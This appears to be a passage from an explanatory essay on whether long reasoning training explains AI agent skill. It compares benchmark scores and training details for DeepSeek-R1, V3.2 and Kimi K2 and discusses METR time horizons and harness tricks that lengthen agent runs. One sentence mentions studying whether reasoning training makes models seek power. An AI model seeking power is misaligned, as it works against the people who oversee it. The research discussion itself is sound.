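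*DeepSeek-R1* states that the finished model can't use tools such as search engines and calculators to improve its answers, but that an environment for practising tool use wouldn't be hard to build. The Vector Institute's reference page on *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek also reported R1 to be worse than V3 at function calling (writing tool calls in the required format), structured output, role-playing and multi-turn conversation. None of the main benchmarks tested function calling, so the size of that gap is unclear. Multi-turn conversation means talking with a user, a different skill from repairing software over 40 turns.

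R1 and V3 are siblings, so this doesn't show that long reasoning destroyed an ability R1 once had. It shows that R1 learned to reason at length without becoming good at using tools. The scores from different stages of its training point the same way:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before stage 3 | R1 after stage 3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
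| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, and it was already almost as good at mathematics as the finished R1, but it scored only 12.2 on code editing. The largest gain in editing came in stage 3, which DeepSeek attributes to the added code-engineering and general examples. Part of that gain may just come from following formatting instructions better, which also improved a lot between R1-Zero and R1.

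DeepSeek says that R1 wasn't much better than V3 at software engineering because the developers did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, since scoring an attempted repair takes a long time. On this account, R1 lacked practice rather than longer reasoning.

A later update, R1-0528, fits the popular explanation better. The hosting company FriendliAI reports that it used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000, and supported function calling better. But DeepSeek could have trained the two improvements separately and released them together.

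### Tool use without long reasoning

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a "non-thinking" model, meaning it answers or acts without first writing a long reasoning trace. To give it practice with tools, its developers collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools and generated more than 20,000 artificial ones (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). They then used language models to create thousands of agents with different sets of tools, write tasks with marking schemes, and play the part of users.

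A simulator ran the tool calls, kept track of changes from one call to the next, and sometimes returned a partial failure. A judge model discarded attempts that didn't meet the rubric, and K2 learned to imitate the rest. For software tasks, the developers used real sandboxes that ran the code.

K2 then went through reinforcement learning, which included repairing software from GitHub with real tests. Because this kind of training tends to lengthen responses, the developers gave each response a token budget that depended on the type of task, and cut off and penalised responses that went over it.

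K2 did better than R1 at software repair but worse at competition math. It scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2. On the 2025 AIME, K2 scored 49.5, while FriendliAI reports a score of 70 for the original R1. The comparison is rough because K2 is newer and larger, and the two companies may have tested software repair with different harnesses. Still, if long reasoning were the main source of skill as an agent, one would expect R1 to be ahead on both.

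K2 did have some reasoning training. Its reinforcement learning also covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and the developers used Kimi K1.5, an earlier reasoning model, to write some of the candidate answers that K2 imitated. K2 may therefore have gained some of the benefits of long reasoning in a shorter form. It shows that a model can become a good agent without writing long reasoning traces itself, but it doesn't show that reasoning training played no part.

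### Models trained for both

DeepSeek combined the two kinds of training in V3.2. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the developers first trained six specialist models, three for mathematics, programming and logic, and three for agent work. The specialists generated training examples for a single model, which the developers then trained on reasoning and agent tasks together in one stage of reinforcement learning.

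Combining reasoning with tool use took some engineering. R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived, so an agent that did the same would have to think through the whole problem again after every tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it only when the user sends a new message.

The developers also needed many more tasks. An automated agent built 1,827 artificial environments by filling a database with information from the internet, writing tools to query it, and inventing problems along with programs to check the answers. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

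In this kind of task, the model has to get prices from the database, but the tools shown only look up information. The difficulty seems to come mostly from satisfying all the constraints at once, not from unexpected events. A model can therefore train in many environments without getting much practice with obstacles.

One experiment in the report separates tool practice from long reasoning fairly directly. The developers took a version of V3.2 that had only imitated examples and ran reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks alone, with thinking switched off. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, while an earlier model whose reinforcement learning had used only search and code environments did not. The variety of environments evidently mattered, and the model didn't need to practise long reasoning to benefit. However, the starting model may already have learned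 something about reasoning from the specialists' examples.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is the reasoning counterpart to K2. It scored 94.5 on the 2025 AIME, 45 points more than K2, but its score of 71.3 on SWE-bench Verified was only 5.5 points higher than K2's. The two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so even the 5.5-point gain may have other causes. Long reasoning also uses a lot of computation. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, the model used 140 million tokens on a standard set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, more than any other model tested.

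Reasoning and agentic ability still don't improve together in newer models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model that ranks first or second among open models on most agent and coding benchmarks, but expert-level scientific reasoning remains its main weakness.

### What developers disclose

The table gives the training lengths that developers and researchers have published for some of these systems. It also includes two research agents for comparison.

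| System | Limit on tokens in training | Limit on turns in training | Tools, environments or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32,768 per response, later 65,536 | single responses | no tools |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32,768 per response | single responses | no tools |
| Kimi K2 | a budget for each type of task, size not given | multi-turn, number not given | over 3,000 real and 20,000 artificial tools |
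| DeepSeek-V3.2 | a penalty for length, limit not stated | not stated | 1,827 artificial environments, tens of thousands for code, about 85,000 tasks in all |
| *Long-MDR* | 128,000 of context | 75, reached in stages | web search, web pages and images |
| *Thinking vs. Doing* | not compared here | 10, rising to 30 | 128,000 practice tasks on real websites |

DeepSeek's report includes a sample prompt for V3.2 that allows up to 20 runs of code during a response, but that limit applies only to one kind of programming problem. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) criticizes the developers of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and similar models for releasing neither their artificial training data nor a detailed account of how they made it. This is slightly unfair to the Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reports, which outline their methods, but outsiders still can't count the turns in the training data because it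 hasn't been released.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally publish even less about their leading models. They report context windows, benchmark scores and safety tests, but they usually don't report the response limits, turn limits or number of environments used in training. The popular explanation is most often applied to these models, but nobody outside the companies can check it, so people tend to infer how these models were trained from what they do.

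### Thinking for 100,000 tokens

A model that thinks for 100,000 tokens must have had long-horizon training if "horizon" means reasoning length. But the length of its reasoning doesn't show how many turns of interaction it practised in training.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant of V3.2, is a good test case because its developers trained it only on reasoning data and weakened the penalty for length. It writes an average of 77,000 tokens per problem on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 42,000 for the ordinary V3.2. The extra length came from the weaker penalty rather than from practice at acting. There is also little sign that single-response training alone makes models seek power, since OLMo-3 gave fewer instrumental answers by the end of such training.

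On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, V3.2 with tools scored higher than Speciale did by reasoning longer. V3.2 scored 25.1 without tools, using an average of 21,000 tokens, and 40.8 with them. Speciale scored 30.6 using 35,000 tokens. We would expect this if many of the questions need information that the model doesn't have.

A large context window is even weaker evidence about training. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, can read a million tokens at once, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), but that is an upper limit on what fits in the window and doesn't show what lengths the model was trained on. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to predict text mostly in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then in sequences of 32,000, and used a mathematical adjustment called YaRN to extend the window to 128,000.

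### Twelve hours of human work

METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. It is tempting to read this as 12 hours of goal pursuit, but the hours are human task time. METR has the model attempt tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human task time, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task time at which the chance of success is one half. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the model would succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

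The formula doesn't include the model's own running time. If the model solved a 12-hour task by writing 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, it would spend about 33 minutes writing, plus whatever time its tools took. It might take 30 turns or 300. A task can also take a person 12 hours because they have to learn an unfamiliar programming language, which the model may already know.

The formula doesn't include the length of training episodes either, and a time horizon can grow while that length stays the same. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete, and the model could learn from short exercises to avoid those mistakes.

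So METR's figure is good evidence that Opus 4.6 can do demanding work, but weak evidence that the model holds on to a goal for a long time, and no evidence about how long its training episodes were.

### Running for days

If an agent runs for days, its developers may have trained it on episodes that long, but there are at least three other ways to get such a run.

An agent may spend most of a long run waiting. If it runs six eight-hour experiments in a row, using one turn to start each and another to read the result, the run lasts two days but takes only 12 turns. Even without long experiments, elapsed time is a poor guide to the amount of interaction. *WildClawBench* (2026) reports the time and number of tool calls for Kimi K2.5 on everyday computer tasks. The model made 13 calls on each of two tasks, but one took 74 seconds and the other 542. On another task, it made 117 calls in 15 minutes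 and scored zero.

The harness can also keep a run going by clearing the agent's context. V3.2 can read 128,000 tokens at once, and more than a fifth of the problems on BrowseComp, a difficult web-search benchmark, needed more. The developers therefore had the harness step in when the context was 80% full and tried several ways to make room:

| Method | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.4 |
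| Summarise the work so far and restart | up to 60.2 |
| Discard all earlier tool calls and results | 67.6 |

With summaries, the runs averaged 364 steps. The developers added these methods during testing, so the extra length came from ordinary software rather than a longer training episode. By comparison, *Long-MDR* claims to be the first study in its field to train agents with up to 75 tool turns.

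Surprisingly, forgetting everything worked best. After a reset, the agent starts again from the question. The harness gives the model the same goal each time, which partly explains why the run looks from outside like one agent pursuing one goal through hundreds of steps. Even a model with very little goal stability of its own could look persistent in such a harness.

The third way is to divide the work among sub-agents, which are separate runs of the same model or other models. If a main agent hands out 50 jobs and each takes 40 turns, the jobs take 2,000 turns in total, though no sub-agent takes more than 40. Similarly, in DeepSeek's system for writing search problems, one agent explored a topic and wrote questions, several others tried to answer them, and another checked the answers.

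The agent that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce machine-learning papers ran for longer than its training allowed. So when an agent runs for days, we can't infer whether its developer trained it on episodes that long, though some companies may train on such episodes.

### How reasoning may help tool training

Long reasoning may still matter for agents. It might make training with tools work better, in which case the two kinds of training aren't independent causes.

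One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. DeepSeek began V3.2's combined training with prompts that told the model to call tools while it reasoned. The model did this unreliably, but its occasional good attempts gave the later reinforcement learning something to build on. A model that reasons better should succeed more often from the start, so fewer groups of attempts should contain no successes.

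DeepSeek's benchmark results also favour thinking while the agent runs. The table compares V3.2 with thinking off and on, and adds DeepSeek's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | V3.2, thinking off | V3.2, thinking on | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 37.1 | 46.4 | 35.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 72.1 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| SWE Multilingual, repair in several languages | 68.9 | 70.2 | 61.1 |
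| τ²-bench, customer service | 77.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
| MCP-Universe, varied tools | 38.6 | 45.9 | 35.6 |
| MCP-Mark, varied tools | 26.5 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| Tool-Decathlon, varied tools | 25.6 | 35.2 | 17.6 |

Thinking helped on every benchmark, by about 1 point on software repair and by 7 to 12 points on command-line work and the varied tools. DeepSeek says V3.2 hadn't practised in these benchmarks' environments, so its reasoning seems to help with unfamiliar tools too. These results support the popular explanation.

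But V3.2 with thinking switched off also beat Kimi K2 Thinking on all seven. K2 Thinking reasons at length, writing about 24,000 tokens per question on the 2025 AIME, compared with about 16,000 for V3.2 with thinking on. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so we can't determine from this comparison how much reasoning contributes. But it does suggest that other things DeepSeek did, probably including its agent training, can matter more than a long reasoning trace.

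Comparing two modes of one finished model also can't show whether reasoning made the training itself work better. To test that, researchers would need to start the same multi-turn training from a reasoning model and from a comparable model without reasoning training. *Long-MDR* collects the closest available evidence, which is a set of published results for research agents that search the web and look at images. It marks two agents of about 30 billion parameters as having started from reasoning models. On one search benchmark they scored 72.9 and 71.0, while five others of the same size scored between 66.1 and 83.6. On a harder benchmark, one of the two scored 57.2, second to an agent that scored 64.2. These results show no clear advantage from starting with a reasoning model, but differences in the agents' training data and methods could hide a moderate one.

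Reasoning training can also make a model worse at acting as an agent. In R-HORIZON's web-search tasks, many reasoning models had lost the ability to call tools. Long reasoning probably helps an agent, especially on complicated tasks, but a model still needs practice with tools to become one. How much faster a model learns from that practice if it can already reason at length is an open question, which researchers could answer with small models and fairly little compute.

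### What a claim about horizon should state

Much of the confusion would disappear if people who write that a model had "long-horizon training" gave these quantities:

- The limit on tokens per response during training, and how many tokens the model typically wrote.
- The limit on turns per episode, and how many turns successful attempts took. For *Long-MDR*, the limit rose in stages to 75, while its main benchmark results come from runs of up to 50.
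- Which later results could change the reward for an early action. *Long-MDR* gives one score to a whole attempt, but a teacher model also guided individual tokens early in training.
- The elapsed time of an episode, and how much of it was waiting.
- Whether the harness summarised, cleared or divided the work, and whether it did so in training or only afterwards.
- The number and kind of environments, including whether they changed in response to the agent and put obstacles in its way.
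- The human task time, if the claim is about difficulty, together with the success rate at that length.
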